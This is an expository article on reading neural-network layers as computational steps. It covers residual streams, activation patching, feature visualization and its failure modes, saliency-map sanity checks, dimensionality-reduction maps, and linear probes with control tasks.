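# Reading the layers of a deep network as steps of a computation, and testing such readings by intervention

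## What a layer does and what calling it a step would mean

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing a list of numbers through a fixed sequence of operations called layers. Programmers choose the number of layers and their general form. A training procedure then sets the details by adjusting millions or billions of numbers within the layers until the outputs are right often enough, so nobody knows in advance what a particular layer will compute.

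People tend to describe layers as steps because they run one after another. Goodfellow (2016), in slides for a deep learning textbook, presents depth as a "multi-step computer program" in which each layer's output is the state of the computer's memory after another set of instructions. Wolfram's *deep learning methods* draws the same comparison with a classic program. Some evidence supports this description. Image classifiers often have edge detectors in early layers and detectors for whole objects in later ones, and the internal states of a language model can look like a rough guess that turns into an answer. But a network that follows no step-by-step procedure can show the same kind of progression, so telling the two cases apart requires experiments that alter the network while it runs.

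### Weights, activations and layers

A layer that receives two numbers and returns four first computes four weighted sums of its inputs, which requires 2 × 4 = 8 multipliers, called weights. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, for instance one that turns negative values into zero. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers could compute only weighted sums of its inputs, which a single layer can already do.

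The weights stay fixed after training, but the layer's four output numbers, called its activations, change with each input. Together they form a vector, which is the state of the network at that depth. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods for studying networks, treats a layer's whole output as one such vector and calls each entry a neuron.

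In a plain stacked network each layer replaces the state. If $h$ is the state that enters a layer, the next state is

$$h_{\text{next}} = H(h),$$

and a three-layer network computes $f_3(f_2(f_1(x)))$. Anything that $f_1$ discards is gone for good. AlexNet and VGG, two image classifiers from the early 2010s, follow this pattern.

A residual network adds to the state instead:

$$h_{\text{next}} = h + g(h).$$

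Here the layer computes only a change, $g(h)$, and adds it to the state $h$. This change is the layer's write, the state after the layer minus the state before it. A layer with nothing to contribute can write zero and leave the state unchanged, whereas a plain layer would have to learn to copy its input. Because each write is added to the state, the input to layer 10 contains the writes of all nine layers before it.

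### The transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are residual networks with a particular kind of layer. Text enters as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model keeps a separate vector for each token's position, which starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. It equals the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far.

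A transformer layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions: at each position it assigns weights to the available positions, in a language model the current one and those before it, and adds a weighted mix of what it reads there. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer is a small plain network that works on each position separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out layer $l$ as

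$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad \hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l,$$

$$m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(\hat{h}_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l,$$

where Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. The layer's write is $a_l + m_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$. After the last layer a final readout multiplies the normalized state by one more matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Some transformers run attention and MLP side by side on the same input, but the addition to the stream works the same way.

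In large models the stream is wide and the sequence long. The larger model in DeepSeek-AI (2026), *DeepSeek-V4*, has 61 layers, each of which takes in a vector of 7,168 numbers per position. That model also departs from the simple scheme. It keeps four parallel streams, stacked in a matrix $X$, and updates them by

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, F_l(A_l X_l).$$

$A_l$ mixes the four streams into one input for the layer, $C_l$ distributes the layer's output among them, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with one another. Subtracting the state before the layer from the state after it no longer isolates what the layer computed, because the difference also includes the effect of $B_l$. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses a different scheme called Attention Residuals. As *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains it, each sublayer takes a learned weighted mix of earlier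 outputs instead of the fixed sum, so a late layer can use earlier outputs directly, not just the state immediately below it.

In *GHC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still call plain residual addition the backbone of modern language models, and the methods for studying layers were developed for it. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most of these methods assume a single residual stream and do not extend naturally to models with several.

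### What a staged reading claims

A staged reading of a network holds that successive layers carry out successive steps of a procedure, each step using the result of the one before. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers on a task for which one can write such a procedure down exactly. The network receives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and must return the digit of $N$ at that position when $N$ is written in base $B$:

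$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

With $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, the power $B^D$ is 16, the quotient $N/B^D$ is about 15.94, which rounds down to 15, and the remainder of 15 after division by 16 is 15. A tempting reading is that one layer computes the power, a later one divides $N$ by it, and still later ones round down and take the remainder.

Each link in that chain involves three claims. For the link between power and quotient, they are that the value $B^D$ exists in the activations at some depth, that an earlier layer produced it, and that the layer that divides takes it as input. This is close to how the causality literature uses the word "mechanism", which Mueller and colleagues note refers to a causal chain from a cause to an effect, possibly through many intermediate events.

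The order of the layers guarantees none of the three. The network might never form $B^D$ at all; with few bases and few digit positions, it could learn something closer to a lookup table. The value might also be recoverable even though no layer learned to compute it. Darade and Thorat trained probes, small regressions or classifiers that predict a property from frozen activations, and could recover the intermediate quantities to a substantial degree even from networks with random, untrained weights. Use is the hardest to take for granted. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each on a small subspace of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions. As Elhage and colleagues observe, two heads can write to separate subspaces and never interact. Layer 30 runs after layer 10, but it may read nothing that layer 10 wrote. A write persists until another layer deletes it,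 so a result can also stay in the stream to the end without any layer reading it.

The order of the layers guarantees that, within a single pass through the network, no layer can use a result that a later layer produces. Csordás and colleagues infer that a network that solves a problem by combining subresults has to place each combining step after the steps that supply it, so problems with longer chains of steps should occupy more layers. Experiments can test this prediction, and a network may well fail it.

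### Decodable and used

Information is decodable if a probe or other outside method can recover it from the activations. It is used if changing it changes what the network computes afterward. An invented toy network shows that information can be decodable without being used.

Suppose the task is to give the last digit of $a + b$. The network has two residual layers and a state with five slots. Layer 1 writes the sum of the inputs into one slot and their product into another. Layer 2 reads the sum slot and writes its last digit into the answer slot, and the readout uses only the answer slot. For the inputs 6 and 7, the state changes as follows.

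| | a | b | sum | product | answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 6 | 7 | 13 | 42 | 0 |
| After layer 2 | 6 | 7 | 13 | 42 | 3 |

A probe on the state after layer 1 recovers the product on every input. The network does multiply, but the result doesn't affect its answer. Someone who saw only the probe's score might wrongly conclude that the network uses the product to reach the answer.

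Interventions expose this. Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to an average value. Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input (the donor) into a run on another (the recipient) and measures the change in output. Take a donor run on 4 and 5, with sum 9 and product 20. Patching 20 into the product slot leaves the answer at 3, while patching 9 into the sum slot turns the answer into 9. Mueller and colleagues give the standard measure, the indirect effect of an intermediate quantity $z$ on some output measure $m$ for an input $x$:

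$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \text{do}(z = z_2)).$$

Here $z_1$ is the value $z$ takes without intervention, and "do" means that the experimenter sets $z$ to $z_2$. When $m$ is the answer, the indirect effect is 3 − 3 = 0 for the product and 3 − 9 = −6 for the sum.

If layer 2 were rewired to ignore the sum slot and compute the last digit directly from $a$ and $b$, every number in the table would stay the same, for these inputs and all others. An earlier layer would still produce the intermediate result, but the staged reading would be false because no later layer would take that result as input. Observing the states could not reveal the difference, but patching the sum slot would, because the answer would no longer change.

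The toy network also shows why a good probe score is weak evidence that a layer computed something. A linear probe can recover the sum from the starting state, before layer 1 has run, because the probe itself can add the first two slots.

Real networks have no labeled slots, so showing that information is not used is harder than the example suggests. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets correctly. Probes could read the depth of nesting from the residual stream, yet deleting the directions that carried it had almost no effect on accuracy. But when they intervened on the queries and keys, the vectors that determine which positions the model attends to, they found that the same information helped direct attention. A null result from an ablation therefore applies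 only to the place and kind of change tested, and the network may still use the information elsewhere.

### Four readings of depth

The oldest of the competing accounts treats depth as a hierarchy of new representations. The textbook chapter *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* defines deep learning as layers that learn several levels of abstraction, each computed from the level before. *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) traces the idea to Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 work on the visual system. If every layer builds a new kind of feature, removing one should severely damage the network's performance, because the next layer would receive input unlike any it received in training. A hierarchy is a weaker claim than a staged reading, because it requires the features to change from level to level but doesn't require naming a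 procedure that the changes carry out.

Greff and colleagues proposed iterative refinement as the alternative for residual networks, partly to explain why these survive the loss of a layer so well. On their account a group of successive layers all estimate the same features. Let $a_i^k$ be the $i$-th activation after layer $k$ of the group and $A_i$ the value it is heading for. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0$$

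for every $k$: the early estimates are right on average but scattered, and later layers reduce the scatter. It follows that the average write is zero. New levels of representation do appear in their account, but only between groups, at the points where an image network changes the size of its state. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, apply a similar idea to language models under the name "Guess-then-Refine", with early guesses at common words giving way to words that fit the context. Later layers do depend on earlier ones here. What is missing is a distinct intermediate result, and without one there is no sequence of steps in the staged sense.

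Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, explain the same robustness by a collection of short paths. Written out in full, two residual layers compute

$$y_2 = x + f_1(x) + f_2(x + f_1(x)).$$

Information can go through both layers, through either one alone, or through neither. With $n$ layers there are $2^n$ such paths, and deleting one layer removes half of them. Most paths are much shorter than the network. With 54 layers, over 95% of them pass through between 19 and 35 layers. The count needs some care because $f_2$ is nonlinear, so its response to $x + f_1(x)$ does not split into one part for each path. Greff and colleagues also object that calling the network an ensemble does not explain how a layer can keep working when the representation it receives has changed, which the refinement view is meant to explain.

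In the last account, parallel routes carry different parts of the input, which the network combines only near the end. Darade and Thorat reach this conclusion about their digit task, where $N$, $B$ and $D$ travel mostly by separate routes to the positions that produce the answer. Such a network has many layers, but those along any one route mainly move information.

The readings differ in what they predict when an experimenter interferes with a layer. Greff et al. and Veit et al. discuss removing and reordering layers for the first three, and the remaining entries extend the same reasoning.

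| Reading | Remove one layer | Move a layer | Replace its write with the write from a donor run |
|---|---|---|---|
| New representations | Accuracy falls to about chance | Accuracy falls to about chance | Later layers build on the donor's features, and the output follows the donor |
| Iterative refinement | A slightly rougher estimate | Little harm within a group, much more between groups | A small shift toward the donor's answer, which later layers may partly correct |
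| Short paths | Little harm; error rises smoothly as more layers go | Error rises smoothly with the amount of shuffling | A shift that depends on how much the paths through that layer contribute |
| Parallel routes that meet late | The answer loses its dependence on the input carried there | Little harm unless the layer passes one it depends on or the meeting point | The answer changes as if that one input had changed |

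The last column concerns a single layer's write because a replacement must be partial to distinguish the four readings. In a single-stream network, everything after a given depth depends only on the state at that depth, so replacing the entire state at every position with the donor's produces the donor's output under all four readings.

If a network still works after some of its layers are removed or reordered, that is evidence against a strict hierarchy, but it hardly distinguishes refinement from short paths, because both predict mild damage. Severe damage does not establish a staged reading either, because a layer can be indispensable for rescaling the state or moving a token's identity to the right position without computing any step of the supposed procedure. Conversely, a network can pass most inputs along short paths and still run a two-step computation in a few layers for one type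 of question. Evidence for a particular step has to come from changing the result it is supposed to pass on and checking whether the later computation changes as the procedure requires.

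## Pictures of successive layers and what they leave out

People who describe the layers of a network as steps often have in mind a row of pictures from an image classifier, with edges and corners for the early layers, textures for the middle ones, and dogs or keyboards for the last. Each picture depends on the method used to make it as well as on the network, so the row may not show how the network puts an object together from its parts, even though it looks that way. One widely used method gives almost the same picture after the network's weights change, and another can give a completely different picture while the network's behavior stays the same.

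### From edges to dogs

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) presents an early set of these pictures, made from an eight-layer network close to AlexNet and trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network is convolutional, meaning that each layer slides small filters across the image and records how well each filter matches at every place. The responses of one filter form a channel.

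To picture one activation, Zeiler and Fergus set every other activation in its layer to zero and ran the network backward to the pixels. Each backward step approximately reverses the pooling, sets negative values to zero and applies the layer's own filters flipped. Pooling can't be reversed exactly because it keeps only the largest response in each small region, so the method puts each value back where that maximum was in the forward pass. For each channel in a random subset, they showed pictures of the nine strongest activations among the validation photographs, next to the patches that caused them.

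Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edge and color, layer 3 to text and to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects in varied poses. Zeiler and Fergus took this as evidence of a hierarchy of features. They also checked the pictures by sliding a gray square over a photograph. The activity of the strongest layer 5 channel dropped sharply when the square covered the region that appeared in its picture, so the pictures do locate what excites a channel. Pictures of AlexNet's first two layers also revealed gaps and artifacts. In response, Zeiler and Fergus shrank the first filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and halved their spacing, and accuracy improved.

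Part of the progression follows from the network's design. A first-layer filter covers only 7 × 7 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, so no training could make it detect a dog's face. Later layers combine neighboring responses and so cover more of the image. We learn something about training from the fact that the network has dog-face channels, but much less from the fact that they come after the edge detectors.

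In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) produced a more vivid sequence of pictures from GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. They generated each picture from noise instead of working back from a photograph. Their subtitle, "How neural networks build up their understanding of images", openly encourages reading the layers as stages.

### Activation maximization

The method looks for an input $x$ that makes a chosen unit's activation $f(x)$ as large as possible. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) states the goal and the update rule as

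$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}.$$

The program starts from random pixels and runs the network up to the unit. It then computes the gradient, which is how a small change in each pixel would change the activation, moves every pixel a small distance $\eta$ in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. The weights stay fixed. If the unit computes just a weighted sum of pixels, the gradient is the list of weights, and the picture comes to resemble the filter. For deeper units the picture has no such simple form, and the procedure finds only a local maximum.

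Without constraints, optimizing an image to excite a unit produces fine, meaningless patterns that excite it strongly but never occur in photographs. Olah and colleagues therefore optimized each image for 2,560 steps in a transformed space that discourages fine detail and treats colors as independent. Before every step, they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again, so that only patterns that survive small movements could build up. The resulting image depends on these choices as well as on the unit.

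A single picture also shows only one extreme of what excites a unit. One unit's picture looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers added a term that rewarded differences among several pictures of the same unit, some had no eyes, and the common element was fur. Photographs that excited the unit included one of a spoon with a similar color and texture. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and car bodies, so the researchers doubted that single neurons are the right units for understanding a network.

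### Changing the picture without changing the behavior

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined how far such a picture can misrepresent a unit's response to photographs. They first built networks in which the pictures are unrelated to the units' responses.

Their fooling circuit takes an existing unit $F$, which responds to feathers, and another unit $D$, which responds to donuts. It adds a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic picture. In essence the remaining wiring computes

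$$B = \text{ReLU}(D - kE), \quad C = \text{ReLU}(F - k(1-E)), \quad A = B + C,$$

where ReLU turns negative values into zero and $k$ is a large constant. On a photograph, $E = 1$ forces $B$ to zero, and $A$ equals $F$. On a synthetic picture, $E = 0$ forces $C$ to zero, and $A$ equals $D$. The new unit $A$ thus responds to feathers in every photograph, while activation maximization draws a donut.

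Geirhos and colleagues fitted this circuit to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, which let them rearrange the pictures in any order or replace them with the Mona Lisa. Top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the network's first choice is right, fell from 69.146% to 68.744%. This small loss comes from errors by the circuit's classifier, which is right 99.49% of the time.

A second construction, in the residual network ResNet-50, needs no classifier. Beside each unit's normal output $y$ they added another term,

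$$\bar{y} = y + \text{ReLU}(\text{Conv}(x, \bar{\Theta}) + b),$$

with a bias $b$ so negative that the term is zero for natural images. They called these additions silent units. Activation maximization pushes activations far beyond anything a photograph produces, and at that point the silent unit switches on and steers the image. All 512 units of one layer then had nearly identical pictures, and accuracy did not change at all.

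Nobody expects to find such circuits in an ordinary network, but they prove that a unit's picture can have nothing to do with its normal behavior. They also led to a test for unmodified networks. If a picture of "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should excite roughly the same units as a photograph of a cat does in each layer it passes through.

Geirhos and colleagues ran that test on an unmodified Inception-V1 with ten randomly chosen classes and ten generated pictures for each. At every layer they computed the rank correlation $r$ between the activations for two images, and placed the match between photographs and pictures of the same class on a scale set by photographs alone:

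$$s = \frac{r_{\text{photo, picture}} - r_{\text{different classes}}}{r_{\text{same class}} - r_{\text{different classes}}}.$$

A score of 1 means that a generated picture of a cat, for example, resembles a cat photograph as much as another cat photograph does. A score of 0 means that it resembles the cat photograph no more than a photograph from an unrelated class, such as pizza, does. The score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

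A reviewer suggested that any unusual image might fail in this way. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from two other collections, one with none of the classes the network had learned. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same unfamiliar class still resembled each other far more than generated pictures resembled ordinary photographs, so unfamiliar content alone does not explain the gap.

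The result is evidence against treating a last-layer picture as a summary of how the network processes photographs, because the generated image excites the right output unit without producing the usual pattern in the middle layers. It is weaker evidence about the pictures of edges and textures in the early layers, because the test used only last-layer units, for which the correct answer is known. The test also used only one network, and a correlation over a whole layer could miss a few important units that both photographs and generated images excite.

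They also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from the extremes of a function. Suppose a reader knows a unit's lowest and highest activations, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, and which inputs produce them. If the reader guesses the midpoint for every other input, no guess will be off by more than $(f_{\max} - f_{\min})/2$. No method of predicting from the extremes can guarantee a smaller error, even if the reader knows that the unit is part of a trained neural network, or that its function is piecewise linear or never decreases. For every function, there is another in the same class with the same extremes for which the reader's worst error is at least that large. The reader cannot even reliably tell whether an activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

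Two increasing functions of a number $x$ between 0 and 1 can both start at 0 and end at 1 but differ greatly in between. For example, one might rise quickly to 0.98 by $x = 0.1$ and then slowly to 1, while the other rises slowly to 0.02 by $x = 0.9$ and then quickly to 1. At $x = 0.5$ the first is about 0.99 and the second about 0.01, so any single prediction for both misses one of them by about 0.49 or more.

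The theorem concerns the worst case, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces functions this awkward. In experiments they review, people who had studied a unit's generated pictures could tell better than chance which of two photographs excited it strongly, though the photographs were extreme cases and natural examples helped people more. They still consider feature visualization useful, but advise using the pictures to explore, not to confirm, and always together with other methods, such as real images that excite the unit. This advice seems right, since a picture of fur, for example, is a good reason to test whether a unit responds to fur.

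### Following one channel through several blocks

Each layer of a residual network, usually called a block, adds to a running state, so one can compare the same channel across successive blocks. Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017) did this for a 50-layer ResNet in *Visualizing Residual Networks* and concluded that blocks refine features. In their clearest figure, channel 400 responds to a spot of light after one block, and to such a spot in a particular setting after the next two. According to the caption, they did not choose this channel at random.

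The results for randomly chosen channels were more mixed. One changed from slightly curved lines to loops and tighter curves, and another hardly changed. A third had no recognizable pattern after the first block and responded to parallel lines after the second. In the final group of blocks, one channel responded to men in suits. Two of the nine photographs that activated it most were exceptions at first, and none were at the end. A mosaic channel showed little refinement, although Chu and colleagues write that all four random channels in that group show refinement.

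Some of this evidence consists of photographs that excite a channel, and some of it comes from guided backpropagation, a way to highlight the pixels responsible. Ordinary backpropagation computes how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. If $R$ is the signal that arrives at a ReLU from above and $f$ is that unit's activation, guided backpropagation passes down

$$R' = \mathbf{1}[R > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[f > 0]\;R.$$

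The second factor belongs to the ordinary gradient. The first throws away every negative signal, and the images become much cleaner as a result.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether these clean images depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3 with random numbers, starting from the output and moving down through 17 groups of layers, and compared the images before and after. Ordinary gradients changed, but images from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same however much of the network they scrambled. They also trained networks on randomly permuted labels, which forces a network to memorize. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which would look sensible to a viewer. Its images closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that involves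 no training.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why. Consider many random filters $w$ applied to one image patch $y$, and keep only the filters that respond positively. Their components at right angles to $y$ point in all directions and cancel out. Their components along $y$ are all positive, because the rule has removed the rest. For Gaussian weights with standard deviation $c$ the average is

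$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}(w \cdot y > 0)\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert},$$

which is the patch itself, rescaled. Since guided backpropagation also discards negative signals from above, these copies add up instead of canceling, and the method roughly redraws the input. About a thousand small filters suffice for a good copy. The same analysis applies to Zeiler and Fergus's backward method when the network uses max-pooling, as theirs did. A crisp dog's face in one of their pictures may therefore owe much of its detail to the photograph. The better evidence that the channel responds to dog faces is that its nine strongest photographs contain them.

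*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of randomization tests depends on the task, which limits the criticism. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the test. It fails on ordinary photographs, perhaps partly because the relevant object fills most of the frame.

Chu and colleagues also listed the photographs that activated a channel most strongly, which does not depend on guided backpropagation. In another channel they selected, the number of tandem bicycles among the top nine photographs rose from one to six to nine over three blocks. This is evidence that the channel grew more selective, though the residual design guarantees some of the continuity. The part the second block added to this channel responded to bikes with two seats, and the part the third block added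 responded to spokes. These look like different pieces of evidence for a bicycle, whereas in iterative refinement, as Greff and colleagues define it, each block re-estimates the same quantity. *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2024) compares a channel with a block's contribution to it more systematically, by generating separate pictures for the channel at the block's input, in the block's own contribution and at its output.

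### Maps of a whole layer, and a protein that seems to fold

Pictures of single units leave out most of a layer, but another common kind of figure is made from the layer's whole state. Researchers run labeled images through a network, record the state at some layer for each image, and compress these vectors to two dimensions so that every image becomes a dot. The classes often overlap in early layers and form separate clusters in later ones.

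Principal component analysis (PCA) draws such a map by keeping the two directions along which the states vary most. This can mislead. Suppose two equally common classes sit at −1 and +1 on one coordinate, with a spread of 0.1 within each class, giving a variance of about 1. Two other coordinates are unrelated to class and have a variance of 25 each. PCA keeps those two, and the classes overlap completely on the map. If the next layer multiplies the class coordinate by 10, its variance becomes about 101, so PCA keeps it and the map shows two separate clusters. A linear probe could separate the classes perfectly at both layers. Someone comparing the maps might conclude that the second layer sorted the images by class, when it only rescaled one coordinate.

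t-SNE, a nonlinear method, tries to keep neighbors together. It converts distances between states into similarities $p_{ij}$, does the same for distances on the map to get $q_{ij}$, and moves the dots to reduce

$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

Two states that are far apart have $p_{ij}$ near zero and hardly affect the sum, so the gaps between islands carry little information. The method also adjusts the distance that counts as near around each point, which makes dense and loose clusters look about the same size. With a small neighborhood setting, it can break a featureless cloud into clumps. Since the program normally fits each layer's map separately, an island can move from one map to the next without any corresponding movement in the network.

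AlphaFold 2, a network for predicting protein structure that John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2021, produced a more striking sequence. Its main network has 48 blocks, followed by a structure module that turns the final state into three-dimensional coordinates. To see the structure at each block, the researchers froze the main network and trained a separate structure module for each one. The network runs four times on each protein, feeding its results back in, so this gave 192 intermediate structures. Played in order, they form a film of a protein folding. For one difficult protein of the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2, pieces of the structure rearrange over many blocks before they settle, while for another protein the final shape appears within the first few blocks.

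The film establishes that usable information about the structure accumulates with depth. But each frame comes from a decoder trained to produce the best structure it can from the state it receives. This decoder, a structure module, is itself a network of several layers, so it can combine information that the main network has not yet combined. The main network does not produce these frames when it predicts a structure, and no block receives the previous block's frame. Interventions on folding networks can test whether a later block depends on the geometry in an earlier frame.

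### Curve detectors, the strongest case for pictures

The best defense of these pictures comes from *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), which used them as a starting point for studying ten neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1. Every picture generated for these neurons contained a curve, even when the program rewarded variety, and each neuron's curves had their own orientation.

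They then examined the kinds of evidence that a picture omits for one neuron, 3b:379, which is active in 11% of cases across the dataset. Cammarata sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The labels matched the activations well when the neuron responded strongly. Strong responses were rare, however, and most of the images labeled as curves excited the neuron weakly or not at all, which they attribute partly to labeling errors. Curves and imperfect curves together account for 55% of the neuron's average output.

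In a cleaner test with simple synthetic drawings, curves of the right orientation raised the neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Angles excited it less than curves did, and changes of color and brightness mattered little. Rotating an image made each of the ten neurons respond in turn. One weakness was that barely visible changes in a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

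The follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), examined the weights. The curve neurons in layer 3b take their input from layer 3a, which already has less clean curve detectors that also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. The researchers worked out from the weights how the network builds curve detectors out of lines and edges, then wrote a small network by hand that builds them the same way. Its artificial curve neurons responded much like the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations, but tolerated changes of color and texture less well.

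This is substantial support for reading the layers as successive steps. The weights show which earlier features a curve neuron takes as input, and the replica shows that the proposed recipe can produce the observed responses. The pictures suggested the hypothesis, and other evidence then supported it. But the work took months and covered only ten neurons, a few layers from the pixels. Explaining how a network builds a curve detector also does not establish what the classifier later does with the curves.

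### What does not follow from a picture

Pictures of clear units do not show that the whole layer consists of such units. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a larger set. Gorton found curve detectors that do not appear in any single neuron, including some that fill gaps in the known family, so even the most carefully studied set of neurons was incomplete. Sampling channels at random, as in Zeiler and Fergus's figure, avoids showing only the attractive ones, but pictures of single channels still miss information that lies in combinations of them.

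The order of the pictures also doesn't show that one feature feeds another. A viewer who sees fur in one layer and a dog's face in a later one is inferring the link between them. Even the names of the stages can be subjective. Cammarata and colleagues give the example of a neuron in layer 4a that looks like a curve detector with odd side responses until one notices that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle.

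A feature that stands out in these pictures may also have little effect on the output. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs of a car, the strongest channel in layer 5 responded to lettering on the car, but a gray square placed over the image lowered the probability of the correct class most when it covered a wheel.

Finally, when a picture is more convincing, more of it may come from the method used to generate it. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed constraints on generated images can introduce outside biases, and proposes EnergyDPS to avoid the information loss caused by steering an image generator with text prompts. *VITAL* (2025) instead aligns the features of the generated image with those of real photographs, and people in two user studies found the results easier to interpret. The middle layers may well process such an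 image more as they would a photograph, but part of that similarity would come from the method optimizing for it.

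## Probes that order tasks by layer

For language models, researchers usually use probes rather than pictures. A probe tries to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's activations. Comparing a probe's scores across layers shows the depth at which a property becomes easy to predict, and researchers can rank properties by that depth. The best-known ranking comes from BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. It runs from parts of speech through sentence structure to meaning, the same order in which older language software processed text, and many people took it as evidence that language models work in stages. But the ranking changes with the choice of examples and statistic, and a high score doesn't show that the model uses the property.

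### Training and scoring a linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, set out the usual procedure. Run a trained network on labeled inputs and record the state $h_k$ at layer $k$ for each one. Then fit a classifier

$$f_k(h_k) = \text{softmax}(W h_k + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are new weights and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$, to make the correct labels as probable as possible, and leaves the network alone. The probe's score is its accuracy on inputs that played no part in its training. The fitting problem for a linear probe has no inferior local solutions to get stuck in, so a poor score is unlikely to come from a failed search.

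Alain and Bengio fitted such probes to ResNet-50, with its 1,000 object classes as labels. A probe on the input was wrong for 99% of validation images, barely better than guessing. The error fell to 94% after the first block they probed, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. Part of this drop may be due to later probes receiving more numbers. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over the whole image, so a probe received three numbers at the input, 256 after the first block and 2,048 at the end. Comparing blocks whose states have the same size is fairer, and the error still falls steadily from 77% to 51% over the six blocks with 1,024 channels each.

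They also asked whether successive blocks refine one representation or change it fundamentally. These numbers can't distinguish the two, because although the error decreases from block to block within groups, as expected under iterative refinement, it would also decrease if each block computed a new feature that helped to identify the object.

The later layers also don't contain more information about the object. When each state is computed only from the one before it, processing can lose information about the label but can't add any. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the raw data in the image file. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph lets a person recognize the lion in time to escape. A probe therefore measures how accessible a property is to that type of probe. In a language model, however, a probe often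 reads the vector at a single word's position, and attention can bring information there from other words. The information at that position can then increase even though the model as a whole has gained none.

### Scores that come from the probe or the word

Even untrained layers can raise a probe's score. Alain and Bengio found that random layers in a small network for handwritten digits cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A probe with hidden layers of its own can also learn to do the task instead of finding the answer in the activations.

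To measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from memorization, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags, so that "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a language model would not be expected to represent them, and a probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

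They tested probes on ELMo, an older language model with two layers that take context into account. On the first of these, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Its extra 0.1 point of accuracy is poor evidence that it detected information in ELMo that the linear probe had missed. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy, while dropout, the most common way to limit a probe's capacity, didn't help consistently.

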